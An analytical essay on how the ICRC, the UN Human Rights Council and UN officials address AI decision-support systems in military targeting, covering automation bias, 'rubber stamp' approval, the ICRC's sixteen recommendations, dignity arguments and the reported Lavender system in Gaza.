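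The report on challenges to humanitarian law, also from 2024, is entirely the ICRC's own work. It is the sixth in a series written for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and one of its stated aims is to set out the ICRC's current or prospective positions (ICRC, 2024). In it, the ICRC warns that software cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy. If an army's definition of a courier already includes people who merely know fighters, a decision-support system will apply that definition faster and to more people.

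The ICRC also thinks such systems are badly suited to some tasks, including inferring an enemy's intentions and the purpose behind a person's action. That purpose often matters legally, because whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends partly on whether he means his act to help one side against the other. Phone records can show that the courier visited a commander, but they give little evidence of why. The ICRC thinks the software is better suited to problems with a limited number of outcomes and good test data, such as supply, transport planning or the choice between available weapons. If the ICRC is right, nominating people as targets by their behaviour is among the uses to which the technology is least suited.

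### The warning against a human rubber stamp

All the ICRC's main texts on decision support since 2024 use the phrase "rubber stamp", and its meaning has become more exact. In the observations on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC used it for a decision-maker who relies blindly on the software. To avoid this, it wrote, users must be able to scrutinise the available information independently and, in practice, to disregard the output. Even if the manual allows an officer to disregard the output, he is less able to do so when his superiors ask him to explain every nomination he rejects and none that he accepts.

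The ICRC's 2024 report on challenges to the law explains how even a conscientious officer could end up approving a system's outputs without scrutiny. He may have no way of knowing how the system reached its output. When several systems feed one another, an error in one can spread through the whole process, so that a proposed target seems well supported by the time it reaches him. Under stress, he will also tend to trust the machine over other information. The ICRC concluded that someone might launch an attack based on an output without assessing whether the attack is lawful.

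In April 2025, the ICRC narrowed this to an attack based "solely" on the output. It also said the person should assess the attack's lawfulness in light of all the information reasonably available, including the output. So the test is what the officer considers. He is rubber-stamping if he looks only at the courier's score, however long he spends on it, but not if he weighs the score against an informant's report and recent drone footage before following the software's recommendation.

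The ICRC objects on legal grounds to people rubber-stamping a machine's output. It interprets humanitarian law as requiring a human to determine whether an attack is lawful, and someone who only passes on the output has not done so. A government could accept this principle and still dispute how much thought the determination requires.

### The sixteen recommendations

In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and the ICRC attached its recommendations to its reply. It calls them preliminary and "non-exhaustive". It uses "users" to mean the people who operate the systems and the commanders who order their use, and "developers" to mean everyone who designs or programs them.

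| No. | Subject | Addressed to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human control and judgement | States and parties to conflicts | Must |
| 2 | Interfaces | Developers | Should |
| 3 | Datasets | Developers and users | Should |
| 4 | Bias | Developers and users | Should |
| 5 | Testing and validation | Developers | Should |
| 6 | Re-testing | Developers | Should |
| 7 | Legal review | States | Must, for systems linked to weapons; should consider, for others |
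| 8 | Systems that protect civilians | States and developers | Should consider |
| 9 | Excluded uses | Users and armed forces | Should; must never, for nuclear command and control |
| 10 | Feeding weapons that target people autonomously | Nobody in particular | Must not |
| 11 | Doctrine and procedures | States | Need to; should |
| 12 | Training | Armed forces | Should |
| 13 | Use of all available sources | Users | Must; must not rely on outputs alone |
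| 14 | Detention | States and detaining authorities | Must; should, for direct contact with detainees |
| 15 | Tactical patience | Armed forces | Should consider |
| 16 | After-action review | Users | Should |

The ICRC does not explain why it writes "must" in some places and "should" in others. It mostly uses "must" where it believes existing law already imposes the duty, as with the review of new weapons. A state that ignores one of these requirements may be breaking the law, if the ICRC reads the law correctly, while a "should" is only advice. The rules on nuclear command and on autonomous weapons that target people are exceptions, because they use "must" although no treaty contains either rule in those terms.

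Number 1, the guiding principle, requires states and parties to armed conflicts to ensure that people keep control and judgement whenever a decision could endanger the "life, liberty, and dignity" of anyone the conflict touches. Decision-support systems must remain tools that help human decision-making and must not "impair or displace" it. The ban on impairment is the stricter of the two, because a system can impair an officer's judgement even when the officer still formally makes the decision.

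### Design and testing

Under requirement 2, developers should provide an interface that presents information coherently, without overwhelming users so much that they can no longer engage with it, and that lets them challenge the output. The officer who sees the courier's score should therefore also be able to see which calls and journeys raised it, how heavily each one counted and how old the records are.

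These conditions are in tension. A coloured box on a map is easy to take in but gives an officer no evidence to challenge, while a full list of the phone records behind it could take a day to read. The ICRC also acknowledges that with machine learning, it may be difficult or even impossible for a user to understand how a system got from input to output. In number 2, it asks developers only to "maximize" transparency. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning users cannot understand, but it has set a design goal, not called for a ban, for equally opaque decision-support systems.

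Numbers 3 and 4 concern data. Datasets should be reliable, validated and ethically sourced, and they should represent the place where a force will use the system, including where civilians live and how they move. Developers and users should also reduce bias by gender, race, ethnicity and disability. In number 8, states and developers should consider building systems specifically to protect civilians. In its 2024 report on challenges to the law, the ICRC saw armed forces building datasets to identify targets, but it was not clear to the organization that they were investing as much in data on people and objects they must not attack. Software with thousands of examples of fighters but very few of taxi drivers who work the same roads has little basis for telling them apart.

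Under requirement 5, developers should test systems in conditions that simulate a real conflict, including an enemy who uses deception and civilians who react to events. They should apply particularly strict reliability standards because errors in decisions on the use of force are so grave. They should also consider how users are likely to interact with the system, and assess and minimise the risk of automation bias. A developer could assess that risk by inserting false target nominations into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. The ICRC does not prescribe a method or say how many missed errors should keep a system out of service.

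Holland Michel warned that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that nobody can anticipate in testing. The ICRC points out that training data can also lose its value soon after a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Once the armed group realises how the army finds its couriers, it may stop giving them phones. Under number 6, developers should therefore re-test a system when its intended use changes, when a modification alters how it works, or when it does not perform as expected in the field. They should also tell users about the limits of the testing, for example if it took place only in simulation.

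### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. In number 7, the ICRC applies this to software that is not itself a weapon. States must review a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system or part of the process in which they expect to use one. Software that nominates people for air strikes seems to fit the second case.

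The review must account for users' behavior, including their automation bias, and states must update it whenever they significantly modify the system or use it in a new way. A lawyer reviewing a missile mainly wants to know what it does when fired. To review nomination software as the ICRC wants, the lawyer would also have to know how often officers reject its nominations and whether they reject the right ones.

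States that have not joined the Protocol have no treaty duty to conduct these reviews, though the ICRC calls reviews by them a "common-sense measure". For decision-support systems without the required link to a weapon, states need only "consider" a review. The main text of the submission is also less firm than its annex. In the main text, the ICRC first says that the requirement covers AI that influences how forces use weapons, but then says that states "should" review decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons.

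### Limits on use

Under number 9, users should decide whether to use a system at all before deciding how to use it. They should check that the system suits the task, that its goals are well defined and that it has good data. Armed forces should then use it only for tasks for which they have specifically tested and reviewed it. For example, an army that tested a system for finding rocket launchers should not use it to nominate people as targets because a new war has created demand for such nominations.

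The ICRC adds that some uses may need to be ruled out, but the only one it names in number 9 is nuclear command and control. In 2024 it described the software as ill suited to inferring the purpose behind a person's action, but in 2025 it neither repeated that nor made it an exclusion. An army could still be expected to reach the same conclusion from the general test, since determining whether a man is helping the enemy to fight is hardly a task with a well-defined goal and good data. But the ICRC left the army to make that assessment of its own system.

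The other outright prohibition, in number 10, bars armed forces from using decision-support systems to generate target profiles or recommendations that "feed directly" into weapons that target human beings autonomously. It extends the ban that the ICRC wants on such weapons to the software that supplies their targets. It would cover software that put the courier on a list if an armed drone then hunted for him without further human intervention. It would not apply if an officer had to approve the attack, or if the target were a building or vehicle.

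Under number 11, states need to write their own doctrine and procedures for using any system that is not prohibited. Under number 12, armed forces should teach every user how the particular system works, how it produces its outputs, what its limits are and how an enemy could deceive it. As an example of deception, the ICRC cites an experiment in which researchers made an image-recognition program identify a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Training should also help users recognise and counteract their own automation bias, and it should continue through realistic exercises. The ICRC offers no evidence in the annex that people can learn to resist automation bias, so an army would be unwise to depend on training alone.

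### Other sources and time to think

The warning about rubber-stamping rests on requirement 13. When users draw on an output, particularly to choose a target, they must assess information from all reasonably available sources. They must not rely on outputs "as the sole basis" for a legal assessment and need to cross-check them against other intelligence.

The ICRC had been less strict in both of its 2024 texts, where it wrote that relying solely on *one* system's output was "unlikely" to meet the legal standard. This left some room for exceptions and left open whether a second system could provide the necessary confirmation. The 2025 wording is a prohibition and refers to outputs in the plural, so two systems that agree about the courier do not seem to be enough.

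Sources that seem independent often rely on the same data. One program may identify the courier from his calls while another predicts his location from the same phone records. If the army has attributed the phone to the wrong man, both programs will be wrong. Number 13 does not explicitly require the other sources to be independent of the data behind the nomination, but the ICRC's reason for the rule implies it. The ICRC wants other information because it may reveal where an output is incomplete or inaccurate, or misses some of the context.

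"Reasonably available" leaves room for judgement, since a patrol under fire has fewer sources than a planning staff with a week to prepare. In its 2024 report, the ICRC observed that relying on one output is especially hard to justify in pre-planned targeting, where there is more time to consult other information. The rule sets no minimum number of sources and no minimum time for checking them.

Number 15 concerns time. "Tactical patience" is the established military practice of deliberately pausing to let a situation develop. An army that watches the courier's house for another hour may learn that he has moved out, or that three families live there. In its 2024 observations, the ICRC cited a 2016 US Army guide that recognises the practice as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC also warned that faster decisions put civilians at risk if there is no time to analyse the available information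 thoroughly.

In the annex, armed forces "should consider" how to maintain such practices, which "may involve" slowing down parts of the process. This is weaker than the ICRC's earlier wording. The 2024 observations described a legal and humanitarian need to preserve enough time and space for deliberation. In its report on challenges to the law, the ICRC wrote that maintaining tactical patience "will likely require" slowing the process down. Armed forces buy these systems largely for their speed, so they may have been more willing to accept milder wording, but the ICRC has not explained the change. Number 15 restrains rapid approval more when read together with number 13, since checking other sources takes time.

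Number 14 concerns detention. States must ensure that the software does not worsen the treatment of detainees. The authorities should also keep direct contact with detainees, partly because guards who talk to them notice problems early.

### After an attack

Under number 16, users should carry out timely and objective reviews after using a system. They should examine how reliable its outputs were, how people responded to them, and any effect on civilians or on the users' ability to comply with the law. If the army killed the courier's cousin by mistake because the software had confused two phones, reviewers should examine both the software's error and what the officer looked at before approving the attack.

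The annex recommends a process for discontinuing a system when problems emerge, or suspending it until developers have modified and re-tested it and it has passed a new review. This is one of the annex's most practical recommendations, because a single discovered error would become a reason to stop using the software for other attacks. However, the ICRC leaves the review to the system's users and doesn't ask them to publish the results or let outsiders check them. It also doesn't say how serious a problem has to be before a suspension begins, and a commander in the middle of an offensive would have strong reasons to regard most problems as minor.

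The ICRC lists accountability among the subjects of its recommendations, but none of the sixteen is devoted to it. In the annex's introduction, the ICRC says that commanders and combatants remain accountable for their assessments. It had acknowledged in 2024 that how these systems work and how people interact with them could make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible.

### The benefits the ICRC grants

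In its submission, the ICRC rejects the idea that commanders cannot or should not use AI decision-support systems, provided the systems are designed and used appropriately. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and to consider the information reasonably available. Software can help with both by finding and combining information faster than staff could.

The ICRC gives several examples. AI tools could gather public online information about where civilians are in a city. Other software could help a force choose the weapon and method of attack that would do the least harm to people nearby. Armed forces could also build systems designed to identify reasons not to attack, by tracking civilian populations and warning troops of their presence, or by recognising the emblems that mark hospitals and other protected places.

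These benefits are mostly possibilities, and the ICRC describes them with "may" and "could". It cites no case in which a decision-support system measurably reduced civilian deaths, and it does not say that a force with such a system must use it. Still, a general ban on decision support would be hard to reconcile with the ICRC's reading of the law, because the ban would also cover the software that warns an officer about the three families.

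### How much of this rests on dignity

The ICRC's submission of April 2025 uses the word "dignity" only twice, both times in a statement of the guiding principle. The main text refers to "life and dignity", and the annex adds "liberty". A footnote to each statement traces the principle to the ICRC's observations on Holland Michel's study. Those observations refer to decisions that pose risks to "life and dignity", but the passage they quote in a footnote, from the 2021 position paper, mentions only people's lives. The ICRC therefore added dignity to the principle between 2021 and 2024, but it gives no reason in any of these texts.

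The ICRC describes its mission as protecting the "lives and dignity" of people who suffer in wars and other violence, and the 2024 version of the principle closely follows that description. The phrase may therefore be customary language more than an argument, in which case "dignity" probably has the broad sense of equal worth. The phrase does not state the dignity objection to autonomous weapons.

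The 2024 report on challenges to the law supports the same conclusion. It covers autonomous weapons and decision support in neighbouring sections, and of the two, only the section on weapons mentions dignity. There, the ICRC repeats its argument that a target's dignity depends on human agency, and objects that sensors and generalised target profiles reduce people to "mere targets". In the section on decision support, its arguments concern legal compliance and risks to civilians. The ICRC could have made the same objection to scoring people by their phone records, which also relies on sensor data and general profiles.

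The recommendations on good data, realistic testing, legal reviews, cross-checking and suspension would be justified even without an appeal to dignity, because they help to prevent unlawful attacks and civilian deaths. Recommendation 10 would lose part of its support without dignity, because the ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people is partly ethical. The guiding principle would keep its legal basis but apply less widely, since the ICRC also calls human judgement essential for "upholding ethical standards", and such standards could protect someone whom the law does not.

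If the courier really is a fighter and the army has identified him correctly, an officer following the recommendations would check the sources and find the attack lawful. The ICRC does not ask the officer to consider whether the courier needs to die. For detention, it says in the annex that only human authorities can properly decide whether to hold a person and for how long, and that these decisions include humanitarian considerations such as age, health and other individual circumstances. It does not ask for anything similar before an attack.

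Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, go a little further in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), a post on the ICRC's law blog. They write that the potential erosion of human judgement raises ethical as well as legal challenges, especially in decisions that affect people's lives, dignity and communities. They are concerned about the loss of judgement itself, even where a person formally decides, and that is at least the beginning of an argument about dignity.

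### Statements of 2026

The ICRC launched the sixteen recommendations at a public event in Geneva and does not appear to have revised them. In June, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) circulated a draft resolution that recalls its earlier concern about the human cost of autonomous weapons and other military capabilities that incorporate AI.

Mosquini (2026), the ICRC's observer at the UN, was more specific that month in *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*, a speech to a UN meeting on humanitarian affairs in New York. She said that AI sometimes reduces the time available to verify targets meaningfully or to assess proportionality, and that the distance between operators and the effects of their decisions is growing "both physically and conceptually". She called for concrete safeguards to preserve human judgement, human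 control and human dignity. She named dignity as something to protect in its own right, which the recommendations do not quite do, but the speech was too short for her to explain what a safeguard for dignity would be.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, an undated page that was online in November 2026, gives a shorter account of the organisation's position. It warns that decision-support systems can be unreliable and unpredictable, and that users may rely on them too much. It says human judgement is essential for complying with humanitarian law and protecting civilians, and does not mention dignity.

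## The Human Rights Council's study of military technology

The UN Human Rights Council started from dignity, which the ICRC added to its principle on decision-support systems without explaining why. In October 2022 the Council linked the dignity of the person to human decisions about the use of force, and in 2025 its Advisory Committee wrote that targeting people by algorithm tends to reduce human life to data. No ICRC text on decision support comes as close to objecting that algorithmic targeting treats people as data points. But the committee recommended human control only for autonomous weapons.

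### Resolution 51/22

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/22, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay submitted the draft, although none of them was a member of the Council at the time. The vote was unanimous, according to *UN HRC 51* (2022), a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL).

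In the preamble, the sponsors derived human rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". They added that, "in this regard", human decision-making over the use of force is important and it is imperative that the human element "remains central". The phrase "in this regard" presents human decision-making as following from dignity, but the sponsors did not explain why a person's dignity should depend on who decides to kill him, a question to which Heyns had devoted an article.

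The passage covers more than autonomous weapons. The preamble also applies to an officer who approves a nomination, because he is making a decision about the use of force. The sponsors also recognised that "certain forms of automated decision-making" may cause, contribute to or facilitate violations. Software that puts the courier's cousin on a target list contributes to his death, even if an officer approves the strike.

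"Central" also sets a stricter standard than the phrase "without human involvement" in the later joint appeals, since an officer who clicks through forty nominations is involved, but it would be odd to call that officer central. However, the resolution does not define the term, and a government could argue that giving the final approval is enough to make someone central.

In the resolution, the Council asked its Advisory Committee for a study, told it to consult states and others, and kept the subject on the Council's agenda. The resolution creates no duties for armed forces, and its preamble creates no duties for anyone.

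### Life reduced to data

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2025) completed the study in July 2025, after receiving 22 replies to a questionnaire. The study has the same title as the resolution and is numbered A/HRC/60/63. Its subject is so broad that it also covers brain-computer interfaces for soldiers, propaganda, biological weapons, lasers and nuclear command. Only a few of its 93 paragraphs concern software that helps people choose targets.

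In paragraph 8, the most important of these, the Advisory Committee warned that new military technologies could dehumanise the use of force. Relying on algorithms to classify and target people tends to reduce human life to data. This weakens or even excludes the moral considerations of human judgement, and makes arbitrary and disproportionate force more likely. The Committee concluded that such dehumanisation conflicts with human rights principles, including the right to life, non-discrimination and human dignity.

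The idea came from Heyns's 2017 article on autonomous weapons. The Advisory Committee applied it more widely, because algorithms can classify people even when no weapon is involved. The army's software classifies the courier when it scores him on his calls and journeys, so on this account the problem begins with the score, before any officer has seen his name.

Paragraph 8 combines two objections that need different answers. The first is that people who rely on algorithms judge less well and so kill more people arbitrarily. An army could answer this with evidence that its officers carefully check the targets an algorithm nominates and reject the bad ones. The second is that reducing a person to data is itself contrary to dignity, and an army could not answer this by checking the person against more data.

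The second objection also has a difficulty that the Advisory Committee did not address. Intelligence officers kept data on people, such as paper files of intercepted calls, long before computers were used to score them. Anyone who claims that the algorithm adds a wrong of its own would have to explain what an analyst with a paper file did that the software does not. The remark about moral considerations suggests an answer. An analyst may hesitate on noticing that the courier is seventeen, or that he visits the commander because the commander is his uncle, while a program that only counts visits would miss both facts.

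In paragraph 21, the Advisory Committee used dignity to mean equal worth, a principle it said should govern AI from design to disposal. Its example of a failure is software that mistakes a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. Better training data might correct this serious error, so it has little to do with the dignity objection.

### Is human oversight a legal requirement?

In paragraph 19, the Advisory Committee distinguished AI tools that support human decisions from autonomous systems, which can operate with little or no human intervention. It added that a system can use AI or be autonomous, having either feature without the other. It said its chapter on AI would focus on AI as an aid under human oversight.

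This is a reasonable way to divide up a study, but it assumes that a person who gives rapid approval is really overseeing the system, which is the point most in doubt. The Advisory Committee recognised that autonomy comes in degrees and that human control usually shrinks as autonomy grows, but it did not say at what point a system would stop being a support tool.

The study also granted that AI can sometimes do better than human reasoning in situations defined in advance, such as when people are under high pressure. But the ICRC's consultation found that pressure also strengthens automation bias. If the software is right more often than an officer under pressure, the officer has good reason to rely on it, but that reliance makes it harder to notice when the software is wrong.

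The study's most important sentence for decision support is in paragraph 22, where the Advisory Committee wrote that AI may limit human oversight and people's ability to exercise moral or legal judgement over its outputs. The main challenge is to determine whether international law requires human oversight in targeting, detention and the use of weapons, and how far any such requirement goes.

The ICRC treats the first half of that question as settled. The Advisory Committee left it open, so a government that disputes the ICRC's reading can cite a UN expert body to argue that the law is uncertain. The study contains no answer to the second half, how far the requirement goes, which is the part that matters for an officer who spends ten seconds on a file.

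The only legal text the Advisory Committee named at this point is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under Article 1, human beings are endowed with reason and conscience and should act towards one another in a spirit of brotherhood. The article was not written to regulate attacks in war. One could still argue from it that software cannot treat the courier as the article requires, because software has neither reason nor conscience, but it is hard to derive from brotherhood a rule about how long an officer must look at a score.

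The Advisory Committee's more practical concern is that many AI systems are black boxes, whose workings people outside the developer, and sometimes inside it, cannot follow. This makes it harder to keep a clear chain of responsibility and to give victims a remedy. The Committee noted that armed forces increasingly use these technologies for tasks such as verification and target selection. It welcomed research on AI that can explain its outputs, but warned that greater transparency may expose private information or a system's weak points.

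### The chapter on autonomous weapons

The Advisory Committee devoted a nine-paragraph chapter to autonomous weapons. It thought they raised distinctive problems of human dignity, human control and transparency, but it mostly described the disagreement about the weapons and did not try to resolve it. Supporters of a ban say the weapons may violate the Martens Clause. Others think the clause supports regulation but not a ban, and some opponents of a ban doubt that it has much legal force.

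States broadly agree that people should keep control over lethal autonomous weapons. But the Advisory Committee found no specific international standards to secure that control, and no agreement among the government experts meeting under the CCW on what makes it "meaningful". It also doubted whether the law on state responsibility, which is based on human conduct, can deal with a weapon that behaves in ways nobody could have foreseen. It wanted legal reviews of such weapons to cover human rights obligations, including the rights to life and privacy, and wanted lawyers involved from the design stage.

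The Advisory Committee was cautious about the dignity objection. It wrote that doubts remain about whether decisions by machines are compatible with human rights principles, citing Heyns's 2013 report. Later in the study, it added that careful design might not remove these doubts if the use of autonomous weapons conflicts with the protection of human dignity. Heyns had answered that question by 2017, but the Advisory Committee still treated it as open eight years later.

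In this chapter, the Advisory Committee warned that a lack of transparency in "AI-driven targeting" generally may make it difficult to establish who is criminally responsible for a war crime, or whether a state is responsible for a violation. This applies to decision support at least as much as to autonomous weapons. If a strike kills the courier's cousin, the officer can say the software misled him, and the developer can say an officer was supposed to check its output.

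### Less time to decide

The study discusses shrinking decision time and automation bias mainly in connection with nuclear weapons. AI can work faster than people can follow, and the Advisory Committee feared that this speed could leave leaders so little time to decide on a nuclear response that effective human control would become difficult. It saw this as a serious concern for dignity and human rights, and also warned of automation bias among the operators.

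The same reasoning applies to an officer with a queue of target nominations. It is stronger in one respect, because an army preparing to attack a courier at home can often choose how long to take, unlike a government that believes missiles are on their way. The pressure to approve the courier's name within seconds may come only from the number of other names waiting. The Advisory Committee did not draw this comparison.

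The study came nearest to addressing dignity in AI-assisted targeting in paragraph 71, which covers the use of new military technologies in general. It called for strict legal standards to secure human dignity, meaningful human oversight, transparency and accountability, especially where AI could lead to automation bias or the loss of meaningful human control. The passage dates back at least to a February 2025 draft, which Raja (2025) described for the Third World Network in *HRC's "think tank" holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February*. It is general enough to cover rapid approval of nominated targets, but it is not one of the study's recommendations.

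### What the recommendations cover

The study ends with eleven recommendations, in paragraphs 83 to 93. Only the one in paragraph 87 deals with human control. Under that recommendation, States must ensure that nobody develops or deploys autonomous weapon systems that operate without meaningful human control, and must adopt clear and binding rules to that end.

None of the eleven mentions decision-support systems. None would set a minimum time to review a target or limit how many targets one person may approve. Human Rights Watch, in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), calls for meaningful human control "with regard to speed and scale". The Advisory Committee did not explain the omission. Part of the reason may be that the Committee had already described support tools as being under human oversight in paragraph 19, so it had less cause to demand it.

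Some of the general recommendations could still apply to software that nominates targets:

- **National rules (paragraph 83).** States should adopt policies and regulations for new military technologies, with strong legal reviews of weapons and ways to investigate violations. The part on reviews refers to weapons, so an army could say that its nomination software is not one. The ICRC's recommendation on legal review leaves less room for that argument.
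- **Dangerous technologies (paragraph 86).** States should consider binding or other effective measures against technologies that carry a high risk of misuse or of irreparable harm. A mistaken killing is irreparable, but the examples given are mass surveillance and technologies that threaten people's bodily and mental integrity.
- **Impact assessments (paragraph 88).** States should assess the risks and human rights effects of every kind of new military technology. Independent bodies, such as national human rights institutions, must lead the work, and states should use the results to prevent harm and suspend high-risk technologies.
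- **Companies (paragraphs 90 and 91).** Firms that supply armed forces should look for and remove bias, carry out due diligence on human rights, and accept reporting and independent verification as a remedy for the secrecy of their industry.

Paragraph 88 is the most useful of these. The ICRC leaves the review of a decision-support system after an attack to the people who used it, while the Advisory Committee wanted outsiders to lead it. An independent body could ask the army how long its officers spend on each nomination and how many they reject. It would probably need classified records to check the answers, and the study has no proposal for obtaining them from an unwilling defence ministry.

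### India's objection

India opposed the Council's involvement from the start. On the day the Council adopted the resolution, India's permanent mission in Geneva said in *General Comments by India on Consideration of the Resolution* (2022) that the resolution's scope was too broad and its subject "extraneous to the mandate of the Human Rights Council". The mission said human control was a matter for the CCW. The Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) took the adoption as support for the Council's work on military matters.

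While the Advisory Committee was drafting the study, India added two arguments in its *Statement by India at the 32nd session of the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2024). It warned against prematurely stigmatising technologies that often have beneficial uses, and said that human rights discussions should not pre-empt the results of expert talks under the CCW. When the Council discussed the finished study in September 2025, India repeated the central legal claim in its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025) that humanitarian law, "not human rights law", governs the military use of these technologies. India argued that humanitarian law applies because it balances humanitarian needs against military necessity.

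On the law, the Advisory Committee replied that human rights law applies in war as well as in peace and works together with humanitarian law. It pointed out that states may not suspend certain rights, including the right to life, even during an armed conflict. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion supports the Committee on this point, but it also gives some support to India's argument, because under the opinion humanitarian law determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. The study gives no example of an attack that humanitarian law would allow but human rights law would forbid.

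The Advisory Committee's case is stronger outside armed conflict, where human rights law is the main international protection for anyone a border force's targeting software singles out. The Committee defined the military domain to include security forces and noted growing interest in using autonomous weapons for border control and policing.

The Advisory Committee observed that human rights were largely missing from the expert talks at the CCW, and in paragraph 84 it recommended bringing human rights law into them. It did not propose taking the subject away from the CCW, which at least partly answers the complaint about duplication. The Council would also hardly duplicate the CCW group's work by examining decision-support software, which nominates targets for a person to approve, because the group deals with lethal autonomous weapons. But the Advisory Committee was not well placed to make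 this argument, because it had left such software out of its own recommendations.

The choice of forum also affects which measures can pass. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, whereas the Council can adopt a resolution by majority vote. India did not mention this difference, but it gives a state that wants no new rules a reason to prefer the CCW.

### The High Commissioner in 2026

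Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has a more prominent platform than the Advisory Committee, and in 2026 he used it mainly to speak about autonomous weapons. He presented his annual report to the Council on 15 June, in a speech recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 62* (2026). He said the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for years and they were now a reality. He called for legal frameworks that require human control and ensure accountability. BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026), an AFP report, quotes his statement that autonomous weapons "cannot become a licence for atrocity crimes".

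Türk introduced that warning with examples of drone warfare in Sudan, Ukraine, Gaza and Myanmar. He did not say how many of those drones selected their own targets. When a pilot flies the drone and fires, the human control he asked for already formally exists, and a stricter rule on autonomous weapons would not affect those attacks. In this passage, he did not mention software that nominates targets, although several UN rapporteurs had already condemned its reported use in Gaza.

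On 7 September, Türk told the Council that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous drones, allegedly deployed by Russia, had killed three Ukrainians the month before. Global Issues' *AI*, a UN News report of the speech, adds that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too. Türk joined the calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can take lives "without human involvement", the narrow wording of the joint appeals. The report does not mention AI that helps people choose whom to attack.

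His office's report on human rights and AI, published on 18 June, is broader. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office is concerned that automated decision-making is becoming normal in public administration, law enforcement and the military, which amplifies bias and makes errors harder to detect and correct. Where states cannot effectively reduce the risks of AI in high-risk settings, the office wants them to refrain from deploying it or to prohibit it. It lists military applications among those settings, and the recommendation makes no exception for systems in which a person gives the final approval. The summary does not mention targeting specifically.

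The office also recommends that people have the right to contest "AI-assisted decisions", which covers decisions a person makes using software. Someone who loses a welfare payment can use such a right, but the courier cannot because the army will not tell him that he is on a list. His family could contest the decision after his death, but only if they found out that software had contributed to it.

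## The UN experts' response to AI targeting in Gaza

In April 2024 five UN special rapporteurs condemned Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. They were responding to the best-known reported case of rapid approval, in which an Israeli officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each person the software flagged as a target. The rapporteurs objected that homes were destroyed, civilians were killed and attackers were taking less care. When they wrote about the software, they did not appeal to dignity or explain how much checking would have been enough. Later UN passages on the same software also do neither.

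### What the officers described

The allegations come from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the Israeli magazine +972 published with its sister publication Local Call on 3 April 2024. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. The article identifies some of them by an initial and none by name.

They described three programs. The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender proposes people. Where's Daddy? tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when they enter their family homes. The army then bombed the homes, usually at night, because its surveillance made people easier to find there than during military activity.

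Lavender reportedly works much like Skynet, the American system that scored phone users in Pakistan. It learns from data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how much they resemble those members. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

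Everyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential target. A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

Before the war, an officer who wanted to add a person to the target list had to follow a long process that the Israeli army called "incrimination". The officer cross-checked the evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, and found out where the person lived and when they were at home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of the military wing a target, whatever their rank. Staff could not put tens of thousands of people through the incrimination process.

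According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender nominations by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen someone.

For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. This check could not reveal whether Lavender had wrongly nominated a man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

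### How firm the figures are

Four of the six officers said that, at its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. That number depends on the cut-off used at the time, and it does not show how many of those people the army attacked.

The error rate of about 10 percent comes from the army's own sample, as the officers recalled it, and it is unclear what the checkers counted as an error. +972 Magazine says in one place that the test measured affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10 percent were not members of the military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran a government. A police officer on its payroll is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian in law. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, more than 10 percent of the nominations may have been legally wrong. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training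 data included civil defence workers. A lower cut-off would probably have increased the errors too.

The twenty-second figure is the least secure of the three, because it comes only from B., who was describing his own practice. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said. He said he did dozens a day and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval". Other officers confirmed that the only identity check was of the target's sex, but the article does not give the time they spent on each target.

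Once B. had established that the target was a man, the army could bomb him "subject to an examination of collateral damage", meaning the expected harm to civilians. By the officers' account, that examination was weak as well. Two of them said the army had decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant, and sources said that nobody weighed the individual case. B. said that in the first week they hardly counted the people in each house.

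The officers disagree about how long this lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two to save munitions, which is about when others say the army began to accept Lavender's lists automatically. Another source said tens of thousands of people were added to the tracking programs some weeks later, when Israeli brigades were moving into Gaza. By April 2024, according to the sources, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes. The investigation is therefore good evidence that some officers approved targets quickly under orders that allowed it, but weaker evidence of how often they did so.

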